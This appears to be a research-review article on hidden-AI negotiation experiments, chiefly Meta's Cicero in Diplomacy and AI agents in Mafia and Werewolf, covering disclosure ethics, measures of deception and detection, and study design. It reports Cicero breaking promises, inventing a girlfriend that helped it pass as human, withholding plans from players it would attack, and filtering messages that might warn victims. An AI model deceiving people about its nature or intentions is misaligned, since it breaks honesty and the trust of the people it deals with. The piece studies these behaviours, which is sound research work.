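# Testing AI deception and human trust in negotiation games where players do not know an AI is present

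## What the experiment is and why the AI is hidden

In a negotiation experiment with a hidden AI, researchers have a program play a multiplayer game and exchange text messages with the other players, without announcing that it is there. Meta ran a well-known experiment of this kind between August and October 2022 on webDiplomacy.net, a website for the board game Diplomacy. Each game had seven players, who could not see one another's usernames. They made deals through private one-on-one messages, then moved their armies. In 40 of these games, six players were people and the seventh was Cicero, an agent that combines a language model (a program that produces text) with a planning program that picks the moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero faced 82 people in total, none of whom had been told that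 an AI was playing in their particular game.

A player's position in such a game is called a *seat*, whether a person or an AI fills it. Researchers hide the fact that an AI fills a seat to see how people bargain with it when they think it is a person. What they can learn from this depends a good deal on the game.

### Diplomacy

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the full rules. The seven players play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of them supply centres, and a player who takes 18 supply centres wins outright. Outright wins are rare. Most games end by agreement or at a fixed date, and tournaments then use a scoring rule to divide the points.

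An ordinary turn starts with a negotiation period, in which any two players can write to each other privately about anything. Then everyone submits orders at the same time, one for each army or fleet. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit's move or defence, including another player's. A fleet can also carry an army across water. When two sides want the same region, the side with more support usually gets it, and if support is equal, usually nobody moves.

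Players negotiate because they need each other's support orders. A player alone can rarely push a defended unit out of its region, but a neighbour can support the attack and make it stronger. Promises of support aren't binding, and because all players submit their orders at the same time, a betrayed player finds out only after the betrayal has happened. Bakhtin and colleagues write that success requires building trust in an environment that encourages players to trust no one.

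Researchers can compare what players say with what they do because the game records messages and orders separately. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games between people and Cicero. In one example, the player holding England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, and the player holding Germany agrees. If Germany's orders then send the fleet against England in Norway instead, that is a *broken commitment*. The researchers also asked every person to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and took the equivalent plan from Cicero's internal records. They could compare this *logged intent* with the final orders. Suppose Germany had planned to sail to the North Sea but sent the fleet to Sweden after England's message. The researchers count that as successful persuasion.

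### Mafia and Werewolf

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put an AI agent into 21 text games with people, using the basic version of Mafia, also known as Werewolf. Each player secretly receives a role, mafia or bystander, and only the mafia know who is who. During the day, everyone discusses in a group chat who the mafia might be and votes one player out. At night, the mafia confer privately and eliminate a bystander. The bystanders win if they vote out all the mafia, and the mafia win if they outnumber the bystanders.

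Details vary. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, seat ten players, two of them mafia, reveal the role of everyone who leaves the game, and give the mafia the win once they make up half of those remaining. The nine-player Werewolf game in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) adds special roles such as the seer, who privately checks one player each night. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.)

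In Mafia, the researcher knows every player's role from the start, so it is clear when a mafia player is lying about being a bystander, and the votes show whom the others suspect in each round. Kao and colleagues chose the game because all its strategy has to be carried out through talk, whereas a strong Diplomacy player can win through good moves despite mediocre messages. The drawback is that Mafia pushes mafia players to lie, since one who admits the role will almost certainly lose. The game can therefore show how well an AI deceives, but very little about whether it would deceive if it had a choice. Diplomacy players do have that choice. Diplomacy is also better for studying trust, because a player who supports someone else's attack gives up the use of that unit for the turn.

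### Two deceptions at one table

"The AI deceived people" can mean two different things in these experiments. *Concealment* means that the researchers withhold the fact that an AI is playing. *In-game deception* means that a player, human or AI, uses messages to try to make another player believe something false.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, describes an example of deception within a game of Diplomacy. The AI player Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded it. Diplomacy players accept this kind of deception. The rules don't make promises binding, and Meta describes the game to newcomers as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. But the rules don't mention opponents who are secretly programs, so players who accept treachery by joining a game have not also agreed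 to play against a researcher's hidden AI.

In one message, Cicero claimed to have a girlfriend. The claim is trivial as table talk, but *AI Deception* suggests that it may have improved Cicero's position by giving a human opponent more reason to trust an apparently human player. It could work only because the researchers had hidden the AI, and it also helped keep the AI hidden. Players who accept lies about moves in the game, such as those involving the North Sea, have not thereby agreed to be deceived about whether an opponent is human.

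### What the researchers tell the players

Concealment comes in degrees. What players hear about AI before or during the game is the study's *disclosure condition*, and there are five to keep apart:

- Nothing. Someone joins a game on a site that has never mentioned AI, and one of the opponents is a program.
- A general notice that AIs may play. webDiplomacy notifies its users that the site has taken part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents; Cicero's opponents got no further warning.
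- An AI is present, but not which seat it has. Eckhaus and colleagues told their players that one of them was an AI agent and kept back its character's name. In DoppelBot, the classroom game in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), three to five students chat with an equal number of AI doubles and vote on who is a machine.
- Which seat the AI has. Participants in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) knew that their partner was a chatbot. Their game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any one round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate.
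- A false label. In *When Trust Collides* (2025) the partner was always an AI, and some participants read that it was a human.

Complete silence about the AI is less common than the phrase "hidden AI" suggests. Even Cicero's league games fall under the general notice, although such a notice only informs players who read and remember it. Researchers who use a false label go further than silence because they tell players something untrue, but they can answer a question that they couldn't by staying silent, as the research on simpler games shows.

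### Why hide the AI

Brown and colleagues gave two reasons for not telling players about Cicero. They wanted to find out how well the agent could pass as a person. They also expected disclosure to spoil the comparison between the agent and human players, because people would look for the AI and then lean towards or against working with it. In their earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without messages, some players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, though they often failed. In a seven-player game, six opponents who agreed to attack the agent could defeat it, and its final score would then reflect the disclosure more than its negotiating.

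Research on simpler games supports the same conclusion. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, exploit it more readily, and feel less guilty about doing so. The most informative experiment in their review for this purpose is by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019). Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and received true or false information about which it was. This design separates the effect of the bot's conduct from the *label effect*, which is how people's behaviour changes when they believe a partner is an AI but the partner's conduct stays the same. Bots elicited more cooperation than human partners did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. *When Trust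 Collides* offers weaker support. Men in that experiment made more unsolicited cooperative moves towards an agent labelled as human than towards one labelled as a rule-based AI (43 against 37 percent), but this is one of several subgroup comparisons, with a p-value of .03.

The penalty does not appear in every study. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used a group game in which one member was a bot labeled as either a human or an AI. Any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5 percent of what players could spend. But participants saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not attribute a low contribution to the bot. In Diplomacy, players know who sent each message and gave each order, so I don't expect the null result to carry over.

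Communication may also reduce the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, a single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation with the chatbot from 49 to 84 percent, and once people could communicate, they cooperated with the AI no less than with another person. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because human partners and chatbots also behave differently. Participants also still frequently defected on an AI that had opened cooperatively. Researchers planning a negotiation game therefore have good reason to worry that disclosure will change how people play, but they can measure the change only by running the same agent with and without disclosure.

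### Why not hide it

The most obvious objection is that people who do not know an AI is present cannot agree beforehand to an experiment with it. Cicero's opponents learned of the AI after the research was over, and Brown and colleagues then asked for permission to publish their conversations. In a *debriefing* like this, researchers tell participants what was hidden, why, and what they can do about their data. This gives participants a say in how their data is used, but it comes too late for them to refuse to take part.

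Another objection is that the result may hold only while people do not know an AI is playing. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* argues that honesty works surprisingly well in Diplomacy, but not against opponents who know you will never betray them, and that Cicero's anonymous opponents probably had not worked this out. The article overstates Cicero's honesty (the promise to England about the North Sea is a counterexample), but its argument applies to any agent with a fixed habit, because people who know which player it is and how it plays can exploit the habit.

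Just knowing that such agents exist may change the result. Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players beforehand that a computer was in the game, and concluded that Cicero can no longer pass as human among people with that knowledge. This makes the older experiments hard to repeat. Even players who hear nothing from the researchers have some idea of how likely a stranger online is to be a program, and that idea has surely shifted since 2022.

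### Does it deceive, do people trust it, do they notice it?

Whether the AI deceives, whether people trust it and whether they notice it are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Researchers test for deception by comparing the AI's messages with its logged intent, its orders or its secret role. They assess trust from what people do, such as lending a unit or withholding a vote, and from *perceived lies*, the messages that recipients mark as lies whether or not they are. Noticing can be *spontaneous suspicion*, when a player doubts without being asked that another player is human, or *prompted detection*, when researchers ask which players are AIs.

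In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people marked 14.4 percent of the messages they received from the AI, Cicero, as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. Yet by the researchers' automatic count, Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76 percent of its messages, while people broke commitments to each other in 1.5 percent of theirs. The count is rough, since only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, but it gives no sign that Cicero deserved twice the suspicion. A study that recorded only perceived lies would have made Cicero look unusually deceptive. Players could also usually tell which opponents were Cicero, and they may have distrusted its messages for that reason.

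Eckhaus and colleagues asked people after their Mafia games which player had been the AI, and 59.6 percent of the answers were right. The researchers take this as a sign that people struggled to detect it. But with about seven other players to choose from, random guesses would be right only about 15 percent of the time, so people did much better than chance. The agent still won about as often as the human players did. Its teammates deserve some of the credit, since Mafia is a team game, but being recognisable evidently did not stop it from winning.

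Kao and colleagues measured deception without having people play with the AI. They had AI agents play 35 games of Mafia among themselves and gave the transcripts to another language model, which tried to name the mafia. It identified at least one of the two mafia members in 52 percent of the AI transcripts and 59 percent of comparable human ones, and the researchers concluded that the AI players deceive more effectively. It is an open question whether people would trust these AI players, but they would be unlikely to mistake them for humans, because the AI players averaged 110 words a message and the human players averaged six.

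## One agent, tested on players who were not told and on players who were

Players in Meta's league had only the website's general notice about AI. In the later games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with Cicero, every player knew that a computer was playing. Meta saw no sign during the league games that anyone thought Cicero was a bot, while players in the later games could usually identify it. The two studies differed in too many other ways to show that disclosure caused this difference.

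Both studies tested Cicero, which dates from 2022 and uses a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Its scores and the ease with which people spotted it are not evidence of what current models can do.

### How Cicero plans, writes and filters

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero's language model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. The model writes messages that fit the moves the planning program has already chosen.

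The planner starts with a guess about what each player will do this turn, made by a model that imitates human players based on the board and the conversation so far. A model that only imitates is easy to fool. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which the model, playing England, was 94 percent likely to send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the probability of the move to Belgium became 85 percent. Brown and colleagues suspect that people in the training games sent such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one.

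To correct for this, the planner weighs the guess against each player's interests. Its algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player $i$ looks for the policy $\pi_i$ (a probability for every possible move) that gives the highest value of

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected result given the other players' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation model's prediction of the player's policy. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far a policy is from that prediction. If $\lambda$ is large, the planner predicts that the player will do what people usually do after such a conversation. If it is small, the planner predicts whatever gives the player the best expected result. Meta AI (2022) describes this as balancing consistency with the dialogue against rationality. Cicero used a range of $\lambda$ values for other players and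 one near the bottom of that range for its own moves. The conversation therefore affected Cicero's predictions about other players more than its choice of its own moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and proposes a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but asks Cicero to vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving both regions would expose it too much.

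Once the planner has a move for Cicero, it picks a move to propose to the person Cicero is writing to, choosing the one that is best for Cicero among those the person might plausibly make. The language model then writes a message to fit the pair of moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent. The messages are honest in a limited sense, because Cicero's move in the pair is always the one it plans at that moment. But the planner recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and the final orders follow the latest plan, so Cicero can drop a promised move without warning the person who relied on it.

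The Cicero team answered questions on Reddit in December 2022 under the name MetaAI_Official. One member, the Diplomacy champion Andrew Goff, wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them and the plan changed later. In another answer, the team wrote that Cicero might withhold details of its plans from a player it was going to attack. The design therefore discourages false statements about the current plan but still allows Cicero to mislead players by leaving things out.

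Cicero never sent most of the messages it drafted. Sixteen classifiers trained to detect nonsense together rejected 53 percent of drafts in the league games. Another filter rejected about 19 percent for making Cicero's planned move look less likely. When the choice of message could substantially affect the score, Cicero compared eight drafts and discarded the three with the lowest expected value, partly to avoid warning a victim about an attack. Brown and colleagues also blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", because the model tended to make things up about its personal life and earlier games.

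Mistakes still got through. In one test game Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy about moving an army to Venice, then said it was not a fan of the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, protested that Austria had suggested it.

### Meta's league

The team first planned to use games with 24-hour turns, but MetaAI_Official explained that such a game can take months, which was too long to collect enough games. The team switched to a "blitz" league with five-minute negotiation turns, in which a game took less than two hours. Members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and its players ranged from newcomers to people with good tournament results. In a Reddit thread edwardzachary785 started about how Meta found its players, someone who claimed to have played Cicero three times described a wide range of skill, but nobody from the very top of the game.

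Games ended after the game year 1908, and each player then received a share of the score proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Over 40 games, Cicero's mean score was 25.8 percent and its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. Meta correctly describes this as more than double. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, though, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent. A more natural comparison is with an equal share, 14.3 percent, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

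Cicero was clearly a strong player in this league, though its rank depends on which competitors are counted. By average score it came tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 19 competitors with at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35 percent over eleven games. Within the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament that had 21 competitors and counted only each one's best three games.

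Meta never played a silent version of Cicero against people, so there is no direct measure of how much its messages contributed to this. MetaAI_Official wrote that such an agent would probably frustrate human players and that they would quickly recognise it as an AI. The best evidence from the league itself is a count of coordinated supports, in which one player supports another's move and the other player makes it. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these per game, and would have taken part in 2.1 with the orders it had planned before anyone wrote a message. Talking therefore helped Cicero coordinate, but it still coordinated less often than the human players, who managed 3.5.

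Simulations conflict on how much Cicero gains from writing messages. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32 percent when it could write messages and under 14 percent when it could not. But when Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, the content of the messages hardly mattered. The most useful kind of message gained a player 0.2 supply centres over random messages, an effect they could not distinguish from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Neither simulation is a good guide to games with people, because programs that imitate people are too easily persuaded by friendly messages and copies of Cicero barely respond to extra talk.

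### What Meta told the players

Meta told the players nothing beyond the general site notice, partly because some people in its earlier games without messages had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. Brown and colleagues give no other evidence from Diplomacy that disclosure would spoil the comparison. They don't report how many players tried this or estimate how much it hurt the agent's results.

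It is also unclear which games they mean. They cite *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), where "no-press" means without messages. But the human matches in its appendix were in a two-player version of the game, and the researchers had openly invited strong players to test themselves against a bot. Those players already knew their opponent was a bot, and they had no one to ally with against it.

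Two other Meta projects fit the description better. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), an agent named SearchBot played anonymously in seven-player games on webDiplomacy.net, two years before Cicero did. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) used an anonymous tournament, partly to keep people from joining forces to eliminate the agents. The researchers reasoned that because Diplomacy starts out roughly even, a known bot becomes an easy choice for everyone's first target.

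Meta's worry was therefore reasonable, but anonymity also had a drawback. According to the same paper, Diplomacy players normally use what they know about one another's style to decide whom to trust. In the Cicero league, nobody could see usernames during a game, so players had to judge one another, and Cicero, on a couple of hours of messages and moves.

When Meta debriefed the players after the research, it also gave them a way to contact the researchers.

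### Did Cicero pass as a human player?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero "passed as a human player" in 40 games with 82 people. As evidence, they report that no message during a game indicated that a player believed an AI was taking part. They also report that one player mentioned after a game suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but this did not lead other players in the league to detect Cicero.

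Wongkamjan and colleagues write that Meta asked players afterwards whether any of their opponents had been a computer, but neither Bakhtin and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues report such a question. The omission is surprising, because Meta hid Cicero partly to find out how well it could pass as human. The team wrote to every player at the end anyway, and could have asked them to name any opponent they suspected before revealing the answer.

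The absence of accusations is weak evidence that players did not suspect Cicero. A player with five minutes to negotiate with up to six others has little reason to tell one of them that it sounds like a bot. Someone who wanted to act on the suspicion would tell a potential ally, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not specify whether they searched messages between human players or only Cicero's own conversations. They also do not report how often players on the site accuse anyone of being a bot. If such accusations are very rare, one would expect none against Cicero whether or not people had doubts.

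Conditions in the league also made Cicero hard to catch:

- Of the 82 people, 37 met it in only one game, so they had no chance to recognise its habits a second time.
- Hidden usernames made it harder for the others to connect one game with the next.
- The filters blocked many of the personal topics on which the model would have invented things.
- The turns were short. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves suspect that time pressure kept Cicero's mistakes from raising more suspicion, and MetaAI_Official wrote that players with 24-hour turns would have had more time to question them.

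Players like to discuss a game after it ends, and these conversations could also have revealed that Cicero was an AI. The team considered ways for Cicero to take part, such as having a person write for it, but according to MetaAI_Official each option felt like faking it. Cicero apparently stayed out of these conversations. That was the more honest choice, but it also meant that other players could not judge Cicero by its post-game conversation, as they could every human player.

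The evidence does support the narrower claim that Cicero played 40 fast games with people who had no particular reason to look for a bot, and none of them openly exposed it. We don't know whether those people would have called it human if asked.

### The same agent, with a warning

On the day Meta announced Cicero, the blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022) proposed repeating the study but explicitly warning players about the agent, to see whether good players would find its weaknesses or ally against it. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran a similar study with a different aim. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a university account of the project, says it shifted attention from Cicero's win rate to its skill at deceiving and persuading.

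The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including groups on Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. An ethics board approved the study. Players knew its purpose, gave their consent and could withdraw at any time. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Across all 24 games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. Negotiation turns lasted ten minutes.

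Players had much more to do than in an ordinary game. Besides entering their planned moves, they marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. They also guessed which opponents were human.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe this as winning nearly always and take it as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero held 59 percent of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. Twenty is still well above that, though less striking than 20 wins by a single Cicero against six people would be.

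Supply centres are a better measure of Cicero's strength, because they allow a comparison between Cicero and people playing the same power. Cicero ended with more centres on average as each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people 1.0, and very small for Italy, at 4.1 against 3.9. Some of these averages come from very few games, since only five people played England, for example.

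Players were also fairly good at identifying which opponents were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of seats a player labelled as Cicero that really were Cicero with the share of Cicero seats the player found. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Newcomers to Cicero reached 0.77, and people who had played it before did better. About two-thirds of a player's opponents were Cicero, so a fair part of such a score could come from guessing "bot" every time. The rise during the game is better evidence that players could recognize Cicero, because the number of bots stayed the same.

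### Why the contrast does not isolate disclosure

| | Meta's league (Bakhtin and colleagues) | Games with a warning (Wongkamjan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 40 | 24 |
| Seats in each game | 1 Cicero, 6 people | 3 to 5 Ciceros, 2 to 4 people |
| Negotiation time per turn | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Players | Members of an online league | Forum recruits, at least $70 a game |
| What players knew about AI | General notice on the website | A computer was in the game, seat not given |
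| Questions about who was a bot | None reported | Guesses about each opponent |
| Playing results | Mean score 25.8 percent | 20 wins |
| Signs that people noticed | None during play, one remark afterwards | F-score of 0.58, rising to 0.81 |

The most basic problem is that the last row uses a different measure for each study. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored how well players identified the AI, while Meta reported only that no players complained. Many of the league's players may have had doubts, and might have scored well above chance if asked to identify the AI. If so, the warning may have changed what people reported more than what they noticed.

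Asking players to label every opponent as human or not probably also changes what they notice, because they will read messages with that question in mind. Marking each message as true or false encourages the same close reading. An unannounced Cicero might have fared nearly as badly as an announced one if the researchers had kept asking players whether anyone seemed like a bot, though players could have inferred from the question that a bot might be present.

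Longer turns gave people more time to probe a strange answer, and gave Cicero more time to write. It sent about 205 messages per seat in each of these games, while each human player sent about 107. In the league, Meta AI counted about 130 messages from Cicero per game. A player who writes almost twice as much as the others is easier to notice, whether or not they have been told an AI is playing.

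Having several copies of Cicero in one game also makes it easier to recognize. A person who gets the same kind of cheerful reply from four countries can compare them, which was impossible in Meta's league because there was only one Cicero. Some of the forum recruits also came back for further games and knew what Cicero's messages were like. All the recruits played after Meta had published its results, when Cicero was no longer a secret among Diplomacy players.

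The playing results are equally weak evidence about the effect of disclosure. Meta had feared that people would join forces against a known AI, and Cicero's 20 wins don't show that this fear was unfounded, because the study never put six people against one Cicero. Each game had two to four people and three to five copies of Cicero, so people could hardly single out one bot to attack. There is some sign that people treated Cicero differently, since they told it more deliberate lies than they told one another. They may have done so because they recognised it as an AI or because of how it played and wrote, and these games cannot separate the two explanations.

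To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would keep the league's format of one Cicero, six people and five-minute turns, and randomly choose which games' players to warn about the AI. They would wait until the end to ask the players in every game which opponents, if any, they had taken for a program, because asking earlier could itself act as a warning.

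## Choosing the game, the comparison groups and the number of games

Researchers may learn very little from an experiment that warns players about the AI in some games but not in others. Players may be able to win without talking to each other, or there may be too few games to distinguish the effect of the warning from luck.

### The game

Researchers can find out whether a game depends on talk simply by running it without any. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2024), Xu, Yu and colleagues took away their agent's ability to speak, and its win rate fell from 30 to 6 percent. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 22 to 12 percent, when an agent in a conquest game could not negotiate (*Cooperate to Compete*, 2026). Both tests used only AI players, so researchers should repeat the check with people.

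O'Neill and colleagues designed their game to depend less on planning than Diplomacy does, which suits a language model without a separate planning program. In Diplomacy, a model that keeps losing units gives other players little reason to ally with it, whatever it writes. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of holding two particular regions. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages.

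Private talk is better for studying trust between two players, because each message has one recipient and a player can tell two neighbours different things. In Mafia's group chat, a liar has to convince everyone at once, and an accusation that someone is a bot reaches everybody within seconds. Opinions collected from six players may therefore be closer to one group opinion than to six independent ones.

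It also matters who can check whether a promise was kept. In Diplomacy, both researchers and players can, because everyone sees the orders after each turn. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, players see only the territories they hold or border and the actions that involve them. If an ally promises to attack someone on the far side of the map and doesn't, the other player may never find out, but researchers can see it in the game's records.

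*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (2021) used a game in which a person decides whether to trust a partner, which may be another person, a humanoid robot or a computer. A partner who honours that trust gets 10 euros, and the person has a 5/6 chance of getting 12 euros and a 1/6 chance of getting nothing. A partner who betrays it gets 14 euros, and the person gets nothing. A person who gets nothing therefore can't be certain whether the cause was betrayal or bad luck. If they had thought both choices equally likely, they should now put the chance of betrayal at 6/7, so an honest but unlucky partner will look dishonest. This game suits studies of how people judge an AI when they lack proof. To learn whether people stop trusting an AI that breaks its word, researchers need a game in which people can see that it has.

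A longer game gives alliances time to form and break, but more players leave before the end. If each of six players has a 5 percent chance of dropping out, only about 74 percent of games will finish with all six. Players paid by the hour, as in Xu and colleagues' study, have little reason to mind a betrayal beyond wanting to win. A bonus for points or wins gives them more to lose, whereas a bonus for spotting lies or bots would prompt them to look for these.

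Experienced players know what normal play looks like, so they are more likely to notice an odd message, but they are scarce. Novices are easier to recruit, but they may blame an AI's strange offer on their own inexperience, and they improve during the study. A short game reduces that problem. O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 students and faculty from their university, gave them the rules but no tactical advice, and did not tell them which language models they were playing. The participants won 41.5 percent of their games, while a mix of AI agents won 22 percent from the same starting positions.

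### How many seats the AI takes

With one AI in seven seats, people still deal mostly with people. Each extra AI seat changes how many pairs of players there are to study:

| AI seats out of seven | Human–AI pairs | Human–human pairs | AI–AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

In a seven-player game, going from one AI to two raises the number of human–AI pairs from 6 to 10, but a third AI raises it only to 12. Going from one AI to three also cuts the number of human pairs available for comparison from 15 to 6. The extra human–AI pairs add less information than their number suggests, because a player betrayed by one copy of a model may distrust the other copies. The make-up of the group can also change how people treat an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) falsely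 labelled some people as AIs and found that the earnings gap between players labelled human and those labelled AI was nearly twice as large in groups with a human-labelled majority.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, instead put one person among seven language models in Werewolf. The person's side won 7 of 10 games when the person was on the good side and 8 of 10 when the person was a werewolf. Ten games are too few to estimate a win rate precisely, since 7 wins out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The person also has no other human's messages to compare with the AI's. For a study of a hidden AI, giving the AI one seat is the safer choice, even though it makes each observation more expensive.

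### Games with people in every seat

To find out what difference the AI makes, researchers need comparison games in which a person plays in its place. Xu and colleagues included such games in their Werewolf experiment. Their agent used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, so its results are out of date, but the design is still worth studying.

The researchers divided 140 people into 20 teams of seven, and each team played 30 games in a random order. In ten games, six of the team played with the researchers' agent, which used a separately trained program to choose among statements and moves that the language model proposed. In another ten, six of them played with a plain language-model agent that had no such program. In the other ten, all seven played without an AI. Each AI agent was a werewolf in half of its games with a team. The win rates for the seventh seat were:

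| Player in the seventh seat | As a villager | As a werewolf | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 29% | 54% | 42% |
| Researchers' agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Person | 38% | 66% | 52% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that their agent plays at a human level. Each overall figure comes from 200 games, so the true difference between the agent and a person could be about ten percentage points in either direction, even assuming the games are independent.

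Players knew which of them were AI agents, so the results show how an agent performs among people who know it is an AI. The consent form told participants that they would be playing with an AI agent, that Werewolf involves deceptive communication, and that the agent might make dishonest statements to achieve its objectives. It also said that the agent's behaviour did not reflect the researcher's personal values, that participants could withdraw at any time, and that the main risks were frustration and disappointment.

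The table also shows why researchers should rotate roles. A person won 28 points more often as a werewolf than as a villager, a bigger difference than the one between the two agents. An AI that happened to draw the werewolf role more often would look like a better liar than it was. Researchers should also rotate Diplomacy's seven powers, and running 42 games instead of 40 would let the AI play each power six times. O'Neill and colleagues instead had AI players replay the 82 starting positions that people had faced.

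This schedule would not work with a hidden AI, because one team member sits out every game with an agent and would know that something else had the seat. A hidden version needs groups of strangers playing under pseudonyms, with the groups that get the AI chosen at random. The researchers could recruit seven people for every group and send the person the AI replaces to a different game.

### Hiding help instead of a player

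*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) hid AI help for human players rather than an AI player. In its game, three people trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. On each turn, one person proposes a swap with a short rationale, and the other two accept or decline. The 243 participants, in 81 groups, each played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An "Advisor" suggested moves, a "Coach" commented on the person's own plan, and a "Delegate" acted for the person, who could not veto its moves. Everyone in a game had access to the same kind of help and could choose on each turn whether to use it.

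Players appeared under names such as Bear and Bird, and nothing on the screen showed whether an offer came from a person or the AI. Players knew that AI help was available but not who was using it. The researchers wanted them to respond to the content of each offer, without bias about AI. Depending on the kind of help, people used the AI for 43 to 55 percent of their offers, so an offer was about equally likely to involve the AI or not.

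Groups with the Delegate captured more of the possible gains from trade than all-human groups, which averaged 0.537 on a scale where 1 is a perfect result. The difference was 0.084, with a p-value of .033, or .10 after correcting for the comparison of three kinds of help with the baseline. The Advisor and the Coach made no clear difference. When asked which kind they would use again, 44 percent of people chose the Advisor and 19 percent the Delegate.

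Zhu and colleagues took their all-human groups from an earlier study. They checked that recruitment, pay and the interface matched, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so a change in who signs up or how they feel about AI could also have affected the difference. Comparing offers made with and without AI has a similar problem, because people chose when to use it. A study of trust should randomly choose which offers the AI writes. It should also reveal the AI's use in some games. Zhu and colleagues hid it in all of theirs, so they cannot estimate the effect of hiding it.

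### Separating what the partner is from what people believe

If people cooperate less with an AI than with a person, they may dislike AIs or may be responding to how that particular AI behaves. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), people cooperated less with a robot than pairs of people did with each other, but they could see that it was a robot, they could speak to it while human pairs had to stay silent, and it followed a different strategy. The researchers had to run another study, with the AI disguised as a person, to find out which of these differences mattered.

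A two-by-two design deals with the problem from the start by crossing what the partner is with what people believe it is. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, used it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here is an invented example for a negotiation game, where the figures are the share of turns on which people cooperate with the partner:

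| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a person | 60% | 50% |
| Partner is an AI | 70% | 48% |

Write $y_{AH}$ for the rate when the partner is an AI with a human label, and likewise for the other cells, with the partner first and the label second. The label effect is the average change when the label goes from human to AI:

$$\frac{(y_{HA}-y_{HH})+(y_{AA}-y_{AH})}{2}=\frac{-10-22}{2}=-16$$

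The conduct effect is the average change when an AI replaces the person and the label stays the same:

$$\frac{(y_{AH}-y_{HH})+(y_{AA}-y_{HA})}{2}=\frac{10-2}{2}=+4$$

The interaction is how much more the AI label costs an AI than it costs a person:

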